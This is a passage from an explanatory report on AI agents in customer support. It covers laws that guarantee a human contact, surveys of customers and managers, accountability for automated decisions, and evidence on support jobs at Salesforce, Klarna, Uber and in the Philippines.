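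Simulation is also limited because the company has to know the right finding in a simulated dispute to give useful feedback on it, and better software won't change that. If the company knows the right findings for enough disputes to train a person, it can use the same disputes to train and test an AI agent. Simulated practice therefore works best for the kinds of cases that AI agents are most likely to take over.

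For cases like the $700 payment, where nobody can be sure of the answer, trainees would have to learn from specialists. A trainee could write a finding before seeing the specialist's, then discuss any differences with the specialist. Spending an hour a week with each of nine trainees would take about 4% of the eight specialists' time, and a thousand escalated cases a month would provide plenty of material. Nobody seems to have tested this in customer support.

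## Laws and customer preferences that keep a person available

The thin-layer view is based on three reasons to keep people even after an agent does the work better: laws, customers' wishes, and a company's need for someone to answer for its decisions.

### Which laws bind companies now

Two of the six measures in the table already bind companies, and a third will by the end of December 2026.

| Measure | What it gives the customer | Status in early December 2026 |
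|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), Article 22 | A person's review of some automated decisions | Binding since 2018 |
| EU directive on financial services sold at a distance | A person on request when the online process is fully automated | Applies since June 19, through national laws |
| Spain's Law 10/2025 | A person on request, then a supervisor | In force, but companies have until December 28 to adapt |
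| EU AI Act, Article 14 | Human oversight of "high-risk" AI systems | Delayed |
| EU Digital Fairness Act | Not settled | Proposed on November 11 |
| Keep Call Centers in America Act | A person in the United States on request | US bill, not passed |

Spain's law has the most detailed rules on reaching a person. According to Spain's official gazette, BOE (2025), a company may not use automated answering as its only channel. A customer talking to a chatbot must be able to ask for a person at any moment, and the company must connect, on average, 95% of those requests to one within three minutes. According to Clifford Chance's *Píldoras legales sobre protección de consumidores (I)* (2026), this time limit applies to telephone calls. A customer who is unhappy with the first person can ask for a human supervisor or a quality department. If the transfer would take more than three minutes, the company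 may call back the same working day.

A Spanish airline therefore couldn't copy the simulated bank described earlier, where the agent may not transfer a customer it can help until the customer has asked four times.

The law covers providers of basic services such as energy, transport and post, whatever their size. It also covers other companies that sell to consumers in Spain if they have at least 250 workers, more than €50 million in annual turnover or a balance sheet above €43 million. It came into force on December 28, 2025, and gave companies 12 months to adapt (KPMG, 2026). Banks follow their own sector's rules first, and the law fills the gaps. The law also changed how banks handle complaints (Palá Laguna, 2026, *Los servicios de atención al cliente de las entidades financieras*).

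A company that refuses a claim must give full reasons, not a generic reply. But neither this rule nor the one on reaching a person requires the worker on the line to be able to change the decision, so an AI agent could decide the claim and a worker could read out its reasons.

The EU directive is narrower. Morrison Foerster's *European Digital Compliance* describes a right to request human intervention when a seller of financial services relies on fully automated online processes. Countries have put the directive into national law at different speeds, and Ireland's finance ministry was still working on it in July, according to Wilson's *EU gives consumers right to talk to human instead of AI chatbot*. The right covers only financial services sold at a distance, although Wilson's article presents it as a right for shoppers in general. It also applies mainly before the customer signs. Where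 a customer makes a series of similar transactions without an initial agreement, the relevant articles apply only to the first, according to the directive's text on EU Monitor. Someone opening a bank account online could ask for a person, but the right would probably not help with a disputed payment a year later.

GDPR Article 22 is more useful for that dispute. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them. A company may automate such a decision if a contract with the customer requires it, the customer explicitly agrees, or a law authorizes it. In the first two cases, the customer can demand that a person step in and can contest the result. An agent may therefore refuse a claim by itself, as long as a person will review it if the customer objects. Whether refusing a $700 claim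 is significant enough for Article 22 to apply would depend on the customer's circumstances.

Article 14 of the EU AI Act requires developers to design high-risk systems so that people can understand, override and stop them. The high-risk list includes systems that score people's credit, but it explicitly excludes fraud detection and doesn't mention ordinary customer support. These rules were due to apply in August 2026, but *The EU AI Act in 2026* (Snider, 2026) reports that lawmakers have postponed the heaviest part of the act.

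Inside Privacy's *Digital Fairness Act Series* reported in 2025 that EU consumers had no right covering all sectors to demand a person, although a chatbot could not be a company's only contact channel. The European Commission's *Digital Fairness Act* (2026) is a chance to add such a right, but it is not yet binding. EU Internet Law & Policy Blog's *The Digital Fairness Act* (2026) notes that the European Parliament and the member states' governments still have to take positions, and that the proposed rules would apply 12 months after they enter into force.

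The US bill, the *Keep Call Centers in America Act of 2025*, would require companies to disclose at the start of a conversation that they are using AI and, on request, to transfer the customer immediately to a person in the United States. GovInfo (2025) lists its referral to the Senate Commerce Committee in July 2025 as the last action. Unless both chambers pass it before this Congress ends in early January 2027, its sponsors will have to reintroduce it.

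The bill penalizes moving work abroad but not automating it. An employer that shifts at least 30% of a call center's volume overseas would have to give 120 days' notice and would lose access to federal grants and guaranteed loans for five years. An employer that gave the same calls to an AI agent would face neither consequence, as long as it kept someone in the United States to take transfers.

### What customers say and what they do

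Gartner (2026) surveyed 3,566 consumers and business customers in February and March. Of these, 87% said it was essential that companies using generative AI for service offer a way to reach a person, and 50% said AI made their contacts with companies easier. These answers are compatible if customers want a person mainly as a fallback. Respondents who were unwilling to use AI most often said that being able to switch to a person might change their minds. Guaranteeing that option may therefore persuade more customers to try the agent first, which would leave less work for human staff.

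Customers may also object to bad AI more than to AI itself. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI Agent* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a poll of 1,001 US adults commissioned by Parloa, which sells AI agents. More than half said they had tried to get past a chatbot, and only 13.6% trusted AI with complex requests. But 85% said they would be very or somewhat likely to accept an automated system that solved their problem nine times out of ten. Fin's best advertised rate, 86%, is close to that. Parloa has an interest in showing that customers would accept better AI, and people are poor at predicting how they will react to a system they haven't used.

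The best test of customers' preferences would offer real customers an equally quick choice between a good AI agent and a person, for problems both could solve. The evidence on what customers do is weaker than that, and it is mixed. Most customers accept a person when Fin's agent offers one, but they give up little by accepting, and they might choose differently if they had to wait ten minutes.

Respondents to a Gartner survey were about three times as likely to have used an outside AI tool, such as ChatGPT, as the company's own chatbot in their latest service contact. That suggests they distrust companies' chatbots more than AI in general. They still went to the company for transactions, account details and more complex problems, but Gartner's figures don't show whether they wanted to deal with a person for those.

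CustomerThink's *How Congress's Call Center Bill Will Reshape Contact Center's AI Strategy* predicts that customers with a right to transfer to a person will choose to stay with the AI at companies where it is superior. If so, the right would protect the most jobs at companies with the worst AI agents, and fewer as the agents improved.

### What managers want

In Roland Berger's *Customer service in the age of AI* (2026), 46% of customer service managers said people should be the last resort for major complaints or escalations, up from 20% in the previous survey. This is compatible with customers wanting a person to be available, as in Gartner's 87% figure, because a company can offer a person after the bots, unless a law like Spain's lets customers skip them.

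The rise from 20% to 46% is also hard to interpret. Roland Berger's four reported answers for 2026 add up to 100%, so managers apparently had to choose one. The share who thought technology could take over most requests fell from 40% to 22%, and another 28% said people would always be needed for complex topics. Some of the managers who now call people a last resort may previously have expected technology to do more. The two surveys also had different respondents, which could explain part of the change.

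Managers' impressions of customers need similar caution. Roland Berger reports that 80% of customers react positively to AI bots, but it asked managers, not customers. The firm sells redesigns of service departments and advertises one that cut a client's operating costs by more than 45%. Gartner sells research and advice to the managers who decide how many people to keep. These commercial interests don't make the figures wrong, but a choice experiment run by someone without such an interest would be better evidence than all three surveys.

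### Someone to answer for the decision

Even if the bank's agent becomes more accurate than its specialists at judging disputed payments, the bank may have good reasons to want a specialist's name on each decision.

Copies of an agent tend to make the same mistakes, while human specialists' mistakes vary, so a fraudster who finds a story the agent accepts can use it a thousand times in a night. Requiring a person to approve each payout limits the damage by slowing payouts, even if that person misses the trick, though a daily cap on payouts would prevent much of the same damage at lower cost.

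Exceptions are another reason to keep a person available. A supervisor can refund part of the $700 to a customer of twenty years as a single exception, but if an AI agent does it, customers can work out what triggers the refund and ask for it in the same words.

The bank may also need someone who can explain a refusal to a regulator or a court. Naming a person doesn't change who is liable, however. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about fares, although the airline argued that it wasn't responsible for what the chatbot said. But a named specialist has a motive to be careful that an agent lacks, because the specialist can lose a bonus or a job over a bad decision.

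That motive does little good if the specialist has no time to act on it. Someone who signs 200 of the agent's refusals in a seven-hour day has about two minutes for each, and people who check AI answers miss many errors even with more time. The specialist then takes the blame for a finding that nobody properly reviewed.

European law offers some protection against token human review. Under EU regulators' guidance on Article 22 of the GDPR, a reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In December 2023 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A bank whose specialists almost always accept the agent's finding might therefore be making automated decisions under the law. The specialists could also agree so often because the agent is almost always right. The bank could check by including some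 findings it knows to be wrong and counting how many the specialists catch.

A rule that reserves cases for people protects far more jobs if they must decide the cases than if they only have to sign them. In the illustrative department, reserving 2% of cases guaranteed eight jobs at 30 minutes a case. If people only sign, at three minutes a case, the same rule guarantees less than one job.

### How many jobs a right to a person protects

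When customers have a right to reach a person, companies must keep at least some staff available. The number of jobs this requires depends on how many customers use the right and how quickly someone must answer them.

The illustrative department again has 100,000 cases a month. This example assumes that each customer who asks for a person needs 12 minutes, that the lines are open 300 hours a month, and that requests arrive at random but at a steady average rate. The standard queueing formula for call centers gives the number of seats needed for at least 95% of these customers to wait less than three minutes.

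| Share of customers who ask for a person | Workers needed if they were always busy | Seats needed to meet the time limit | Workers needed to fill those seats |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2 | 3 | 7 |
| 5% | 8 | 7 | 16 |
| 20% | 31 | 19 | 44 |

At low demand, the law's time limit affects staffing more than the workload does. If 1% of customers asked for a person, the law would require the department to employ seven people to do the work of two, because someone has to be free when a call comes in. Real calls come in bursts, so the actual numbers would be somewhat higher. But even if 20% of customers asked, the department would need 44 people, compared with the 154 who used to staff tier 1.

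Companies can also share the people who wait for calls. Twenty such departments, each with 1% of customers asking for a person, would need about 140 workers in total if each ran its own line. An outsourcing firm that answered for all twenty could meet the same limit with 44. Spain's law allows outsourcing but requires staff to be trained for the sector, which would make it harder for one worker to answer for both a water company and an airline.

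The Spanish rules apply wherever the workers are, so a company can comply using a call center in Colombia. Customers in regions such as Catalonia can ask for service in the regional language, which probably keeps some of the jobs in Spain. The US bill would determine where the workers are but not how many there are, and neither measure sets their pay.

These rights also don't protect upper-tier work in particular. Customers can ask for a person however simple their problem is, so many of the protected jobs would consist of handling ordinary tier-1 cases from people who don't want to talk to a machine. Of the six measures, only Spain's right to a supervisor gives an unhappy customer a second level of human staff, and a company can satisfy it by calling back later the same day.

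## What has happened to support jobs and the people who held them

Support employment is still far above the minimum that these laws would require, but it has begun to fall, mainly because companies don't replace people who leave. Few of the workers who change jobs get better ones.

### What managers report

Gartner has published three sets of staffing figures since late 2025. The first two, released in December 2025 and April 2026, come from a single survey of 321 service leaders, so the apparent rise from 20% of leaders cutting staff to 31% is not a trend. The 31% also includes layoffs that companies had only planned. *AI's effect on customer service headcount* (Gibson, 2026) reports the third set, from Gartner's survey of another 275 leaders in July and August 2026.

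| What leaders reported | September–October 2025 | July–August 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Had reduced human staff because of AI | 20% | 21% |
| Layoffs | 31% had made or planned them by March 2027 | 20% were using forced reductions |
| Shrinking without layoffs | 63% through attrition | 45% had a hiring freeze |
| Moving workers to different roles within service | 75% | 71% |
| Hiring specialists for AI | 42% | More than half |

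The share of companies that had cut staff because of AI barely changed over about ten months, even though the agents improved a good deal. Samples this small can differ by about six percentage points in either direction by chance, so a modest rise is possible, but widespread new cuts would have shown up.

The cuts were also fairly small. Companies that made cuts lost an average of 16.7% of their workforce over the previous 18 months. If those companies were typical in size and staffing elsewhere didn't change, total support employment would have shrunk by about 3.5% (21% of 16.7%).

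A company can make a cut of that size without laying anyone off. If 20% of a department's workers leave each year, a complete hiring freeze reduces staff by 28% in 18 months. At the 60% turnover that some industry estimates give for contact centers, it would reduce staff by 75%. Since 45% of leaders reported a freeze and only 21% reported a cut because of AI, many of the freezes must be partial or recent, or leaders don't attribute the unfilled jobs to AI. If the freezes are recent, larger declines are coming. Gartner's Emily Potosky expects something like this, saying that most of the strategies leaders are using "will take time to produce results".

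The 71% of leaders who were shifting people into different service roles doesn't show how many workers moved up. The figure counts leaders, not workers, so it would include a company that turned three of its 500 workers into chatbot trainers. The new roles might also be no better than the old ones. Similarly, 85% of leaders were adding duties to frontline jobs, but extra duties need not bring extra pay.

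In the 2026 survey, 7% of leaders said they had rehired people after earlier reductions, and 11% planned to within 18 months. If all the companies that had rehired were among the 21% that had cut staff because of AI, a third of those had at least partly reversed their cuts. Kathy Ross of Gartner treats this as early support for her firm's forecast that half will do so by 2027. But some of the earlier reductions may have had nothing to do with AI, and a company that cut 200 people and hired back ten would count as one that rehired.

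Managers also have a practical reason to go slowly. *AI ROI falls short for customer service* (Gibson, 2026) reports that only 4% of service organizations in the same survey had achieved the return they expected from AI.

### Why global and Philippine figures point in different directions

Revelio Labs measured employment more directly in *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, published in October 2026. Using workforce data compiled largely from online career profiles, it found that global call center headcount was 5.3% below its December 2023 peak. Headcount was lower than a year earlier in only the latest eight of 70 quarterly readings going back to 2009, and the most recent drop was the steepest.

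The peak was about two and a half years before the latest reading, so the decline averages about 2% a year. That is close to what Gartner's figures imply, although the two firms measure different things. It is far smaller than the drop in the illustrative department, where AI agents that escalate 5% of cases leave work for 29 of 231 people.

Torsten Slok, Apollo's chief economist, found that call center employment in the Philippines rose every year from 2016 to 2025 and nearly doubled, to 2 million, as Rogelberg reports in *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor*. Between 2021 and July 2026, unemployment fell from 9% to about 5% in the Philippines and from around 7% to 6% in India. Slok argues that if AI were displacing office workers on a large scale, it would show in these countries first.

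Both sets of figures can be right, for three reasons:

- They cover different work. Slok's data come from the Philippine trade association for information technology and business processing, whose members also do accounting, software and other back-office work. Revelio counts call centers only.
- They cover different places. Call centers can grow in one country while the world total falls, especially if some of the growth is work that has moved there from elsewhere. Revelio found that the decline began in high-income countries.
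- They cover different periods. Slok's employment series ends in 2025, and Revelio's largest drop came after that.

The unemployment rates add little evidence about support jobs. The Philippines has a labor force of around 50 million, and its outsourcing industry employs about 1.9 million people. If the industry lost 5.3% of its jobs, about 100,000 people would be affected, or 0.2% of the labor force. A change that small would be indistinguishable from ordinary movement in the unemployment rate, particularly when the comparison starts in 2021, during the pandemic.

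Sellers reports that the industry expects to employ 1.96 million people at the end of 2026, about 3% more than a year earlier. In 2022 it planned for 2.5 million jobs by 2028, but it now expects between 1.85 million and 2.14 million. At the lower end, employment would fall by about 110,000 in the two years after 2026. Jack Madrid, who heads the industry association, attributes the revision to AI, changes in what clients buy and stronger competition from other countries, but he didn't say how much each contributed.

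The United States has about 2.8 million call center workers, the most of any country, compared with about 1.8 million in the Philippines and 1.6 million in India, according to rough counts in the comments on the online essay *Where will call center workers go*. One commenter points out that customer service had been among the faster-shrinking occupations in the Bureau of Labor Statistics' tables for years before language models arrived, because companies were outsourcing the work.

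The Bureau projects a 5% fall over ten years, which would remove about 140,000 of these jobs, or roughly half a percent a year. Revelio finds call centers shrinking about four times as fast worldwide. When the trade magazine Contact Center Pipeline (2025) asked industry figures about an earlier version of the projection, one, Liz Griffin, replied that customer service was "evolving", not shrinking.

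### Where call center workers go

The best available evidence on whether people move up comes from Revelio, which also followed workers in middle-income countries who changed jobs. Of these, 10.8% went into technical support, customer success (helping business clients get more out of a product), or software and data, and their median pay rose by 7% to 13%. Half of all the job changers went into other customer service, sales or office jobs, usually for less pay. The remaining two-fifths went elsewhere.

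So about one mover in nine reached the kind of job managers have in mind, and even that is an overestimate, because only technical support and perhaps customer success resemble an upper tier of support. Revelio finds that technical and other better-paid office work in these countries is still growing, but most former call center workers don't get those jobs.

But these figures can't show how often companies keep the promise to their own staff. A tier-1 worker who becomes a disputes specialist at the same bank may still count as a call center worker, so Revelio could miss the promotion. The 10.8% describes people who left call center work, including many who chose to leave. Without the same share from before 2023, we also can't tell whether AI has narrowed the path.

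Training may be part of the obstacle. Cabalona, a labor advocate, told BusinessWorld that Philippine outsourcing firms train workers in voice and soft skills, such as empathy. She described a large gap between these workers and people who can use AI tools, label data for them or train bots. Employers seem to be paying more for technical knowledge, whereas the judgment view expects empathy to gain value as AI takes the routine cases.

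### Salesforce

Salesforce has both the best-known cut in support staff and the best-documented case of retraining. *Salesforce CEO Pressed on Cutting 4,000 Customer Support Reps* (Mitchell, 2025) describes an interview in which chief executive Marc Benioff said he had reduced support from 9,000 people to about 5,000 because "I need less heads". The company's AI agents and human staff had each handled about 1.5 million conversations, with nearly identical customer satisfaction.

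The company kept 56% of its support staff to handle half of the conversations. If people had previously handled all of them, each conversation that stayed with people would take only about a tenth more staff time than the average conversation used to. Managers tend to describe the remaining work as much harder than that. The estimate is rough because some of the AI agents' conversations may have been new, from customers who would not have bothered to contact a person.

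Salesforce responded to the publicity by saying that it had moved hundreds of the employees to other parts of the business. According to an account it later published, the company gave support engineers time during working hours for extra training, matched some to openings and moved others in groups. One engineer with more than eight years in technical support took a certification course at company expense and became a "success architect", who advises customers and passes their feedback to product developers. Another, in India, moved from technical support to persuading customers to renew their contracts. She had to learn the vocabulary of pricing and revenue targets, and her manager let her practice before she took on a full workload.

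Salesforce did invest in its displaced workers, but its example is weaker evidence for the promise of moving up than it seems. "Hundreds" means fewer than 1,000 people, or less than a quarter of the 4,000 positions. The people in the account were engineers with deep product knowledge, already close to an upper tier, rather than tier-1 workers. They moved out of support into jobs connected with sales and customer advice. Salesforce gives no figures for their pay.

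It is unclear how the other 3,000 or more positions disappeared. Salesforce says it managed headcount by not replacing people in other roles, while Customer Experience Dive describes layoffs.

### Klarna

What happened at Klarna, a Swedish company that lets shoppers pay in installments, was more complicated than the usual account, in which it cut too many jobs and had to rehire.

1. In early 2024 it introduced an AI agent that, it said, did the work of 700 full-time support workers. Many of the questions were simple ones, such as whether a payment had gone through.
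2. In May 2025 it began hiring people for support again. Chief executive Sebastian Siemiatkowski said that the company had focused too much on cost.
3. In November 2025 it put the agent's work at the equivalent of 853 people, according to Customer Experience Dive. It was therefore automating more while it was also hiring.
4. In February 2026 Siemiatkowski said he expected the whole company to shrink from about 3,000 employees to fewer than 2,000 by 2030. Fortune (2026) reports that he expects no layoffs, because about 20% of employees leave each year.

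With that much turnover and no hiring, Klarna would fall below 2,000 employees in two years. Its 2030 target therefore assumes that it will replace many of the people who leave.

Klarna's new support jobs are different from the ones that disappeared. Customer Experience Dive reports that the earlier agents worked for outsourcing companies. Klarna now also recruits its own customers, who log on to answer questions for extra money, much as people drive for Uber. Siemiatkowski says customer satisfaction with them is "through the roof", and he presents human service as a "VIP experience", comparable to handmade furniture after factories made furniture cheap. Nothing suggests that the outsourced agents got these jobs.

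Klarna's headcount doesn't include the original agents, because they were never its employees. Entrepreneur's *Here’s How Klarna Has Cut Staff in Half While Raising Pay* reports that the company shrank from about 5,527 employees in 2022 to around 2,907 in 2025, through attrition and a hiring freeze, while average pay rose nearly 60%. These figures describe the rest of the company, though people cite them as evidence about support work. The rise in pay may have gone mostly to engineers and managers.

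Siemiatkowski also says that nobody lost a job when Klarna ended the outsourcing contracts, because the agents' employers moved them to other clients. But HR Dive writes that the company laid off customer service workers. The outsourcing companies would know how many agents stayed, but they have no reason to publish the number. In the Philippines, according to Cabalona, outsourcing firms summarily dismiss workers whom a client considers unproductive, which suggests that workers aren't always moved to another client.

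Accounts of quality differ too. An analyst at the research firm Forrester called Klarna almost "the poster child for bad AI deployment" and said customers had complained of generic answers. Klarna reported no drop in satisfaction. Both could be true if the agent did well on the simple questions that made up most of its work and badly on the rest.

### Uber

On July 22, 2026, Uber cut 10% of the jobs in community operations, its customer service division. The Star's *Uber cuts 10% of customer service jobs to ‘embrace’ AI* (2026) notes that this was the first time the company had linked layoffs to AI. Uber doesn't publish the size of the division, so the number of jobs cut is unknown. Uber also told remote workers in the division to relocate to a hub office, which may lead more of them to leave.

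Megha Yethadka, who runs the division, wrote to staff that it had become "too complex and siloed" and needed an effective organization "to layer AI on". So the cuts were preparation for AI that Uber hoped to use more widely, and she claimed only "some strides" with it so far. This is close to the practice Ross warns against, in which companies cut staff based on expected results. A layoff announcement that mentions AI is therefore poor evidence that AI has done anyone's job.

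Uber didn't say how many of the affected workers it would retrain or move. Sky, the British broadcaster, cut 2,000 contact-center roles in 2025 in a restructuring that CXM's *Most Service Leaders Are Expanding Agent Responsibilities, Not Cutting Jobs, Gartner Finds* describes as AI-led. Those cuts weren't presented as a retraining case.

### Young workers and slower hiring

A hiring freeze affects people who would otherwise have been hired, many of them young. *Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (2025), by Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen, examines the effect on young workers. It uses records from ADP, a large US payroll company, to compare workers of different ages in the same occupations. Brynjolfsson also led the study of AI assistants at the software company.

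From late 2022 to mid-2025, employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, including customer service, fell by 13% relative to that of young people in less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations held steady or grew. The 13% estimate allows for changes that affected a whole firm, so a company's poor sales can't explain the gap. The declines were concentrated in occupations where people mostly use AI to automate tasks rather than to get help with them.

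Critics of this finding point out that companies hired unusually heavily in these occupations in 2021 and 2022, and that rising interest rates hit the same employers soon afterwards. Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen found much the same pattern after leaving out technology companies, which weakens that objection but doesn't rule it out.

Anders Humlum and Emilie Vestergaard studied 11 exposed occupations in Denmark, including customer support, and found essentially no effect of chatbots on earnings or recorded hours two years after ChatGPT appeared. Massenkoff and McCrory, the Anthropic researchers who devised the observed exposure measure, found no clear rise in unemployment among exposed US workers, but some weak evidence that employers were hiring fewer young people into exposed jobs. These results are compatible if companies adjust by hiring less, because studies that follow people who already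 have jobs would then find little effect.

A broader estimate is consistent with this. *1m+ missing jobs* (Irwin and Brown, 2026) reports a study by the Burning Glass Institute and RAISE US, which estimated that the United States has 1.5 million fewer white-collar jobs than the pre-pandemic trend predicts. White-collar employment has fallen by about 700,000 since April 2023, while the rest of the economy has added 4.4 million jobs. The study attributes the gap to people companies never hired and names AI as a possible cause. The estimate assumes that the pre-pandemic trend was sustainable, and nobody can observe whether it was.

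Slower hiring in a support department can also look like workers moving up, because a team that stops hiring becomes more experienced on average while it shrinks.

### AI, offshoring or weak demand

Three causes could explain the fall in call center jobs, and each should leave a different pattern.

| Main cause | Call centers in high-income countries | Call centers in middle-income countries |
|---|---|---|
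| Offshoring | Shrink | Grow as they receive the work |
| Weak demand | Shrink along with other office work | Shrink along with other office work |
| AI taking over cases | Shrink more than other office work | Stall or shrink while other office work grows |

Revelio's data for middle-income countries match the last row. Before ChatGPT, call center headcount there moved with other office and administrative jobs. Afterwards it stalled or fell while the other jobs kept growing. Offshoring can't explain the gap, since these countries receive the work, and a weak economy should have hurt the other office jobs too.

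This is the strongest evidence that AI is responsible for some of the decline, but the comparison has gaps. ChatGPT appeared around when the pandemic's surge in online shopping and travel refunds was fading, which would affect call centers more than other offices. Better websites and apps also reduce calls without language models. And Revelio relies on career profiles, so its count may be off if call center workers are less likely than other office workers to keep theirs up to date.

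In late 2025, Gartner found that 55% of service leaders had stable staffing while handling more customers, so its data doesn't show weak demand for support. A company can still cut its support budget when demand for its products is weak, and Ross attributed most of the recent cuts at least partly to the economy.

Offshoring is harder to separate from AI, because AI makes offshoring easier. Emma Harrington, an economist at the University of Virginia, told Fortune (2026) that companies can trade labor across borders more easily when language is less of a barrier. She compared this with earlier research on eBay, where automatic translation raised international exports by 17.5%. Companies have a strong incentive to offshore. According to Rogelberg, an average US call center worker earns about $2,866 a month, while a Filipino one earns about $243 to $1,948.

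AI can therefore have opposite effects on the same offshore workforce. When a company like Klarna gives simple questions to an AI agent, it ends contracts with outsourcing firms, and offshore workers lose work. When another company gives Filipino workers an assistant that helps them write fluent German, it can move jobs from Germany to the Philippines. The German workers then lose their jobs because of AI, even though people still do the work in tier 1.

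Slok explains the growth in Philippine outsourcing with the Jevons paradox, named for William Stanley Jevons's 1865 observation that more efficient steam engines led to more coal use. As AI makes each contact cheaper, he argues, companies pay for more of them. That may happen, but his data only weakly support it. Employment in the industry had been growing every year since 2016, long before AI could have lowered the cost of a call, so whatever caused the earlier growth could also have caused the later growth. The industry has also cut its plans for 2028, which is odd if cheaper contacts are bringing in more work than AI takes away. Headcount can also hold steady while pay gets worse, as Slok's own study with Edlich suggests.
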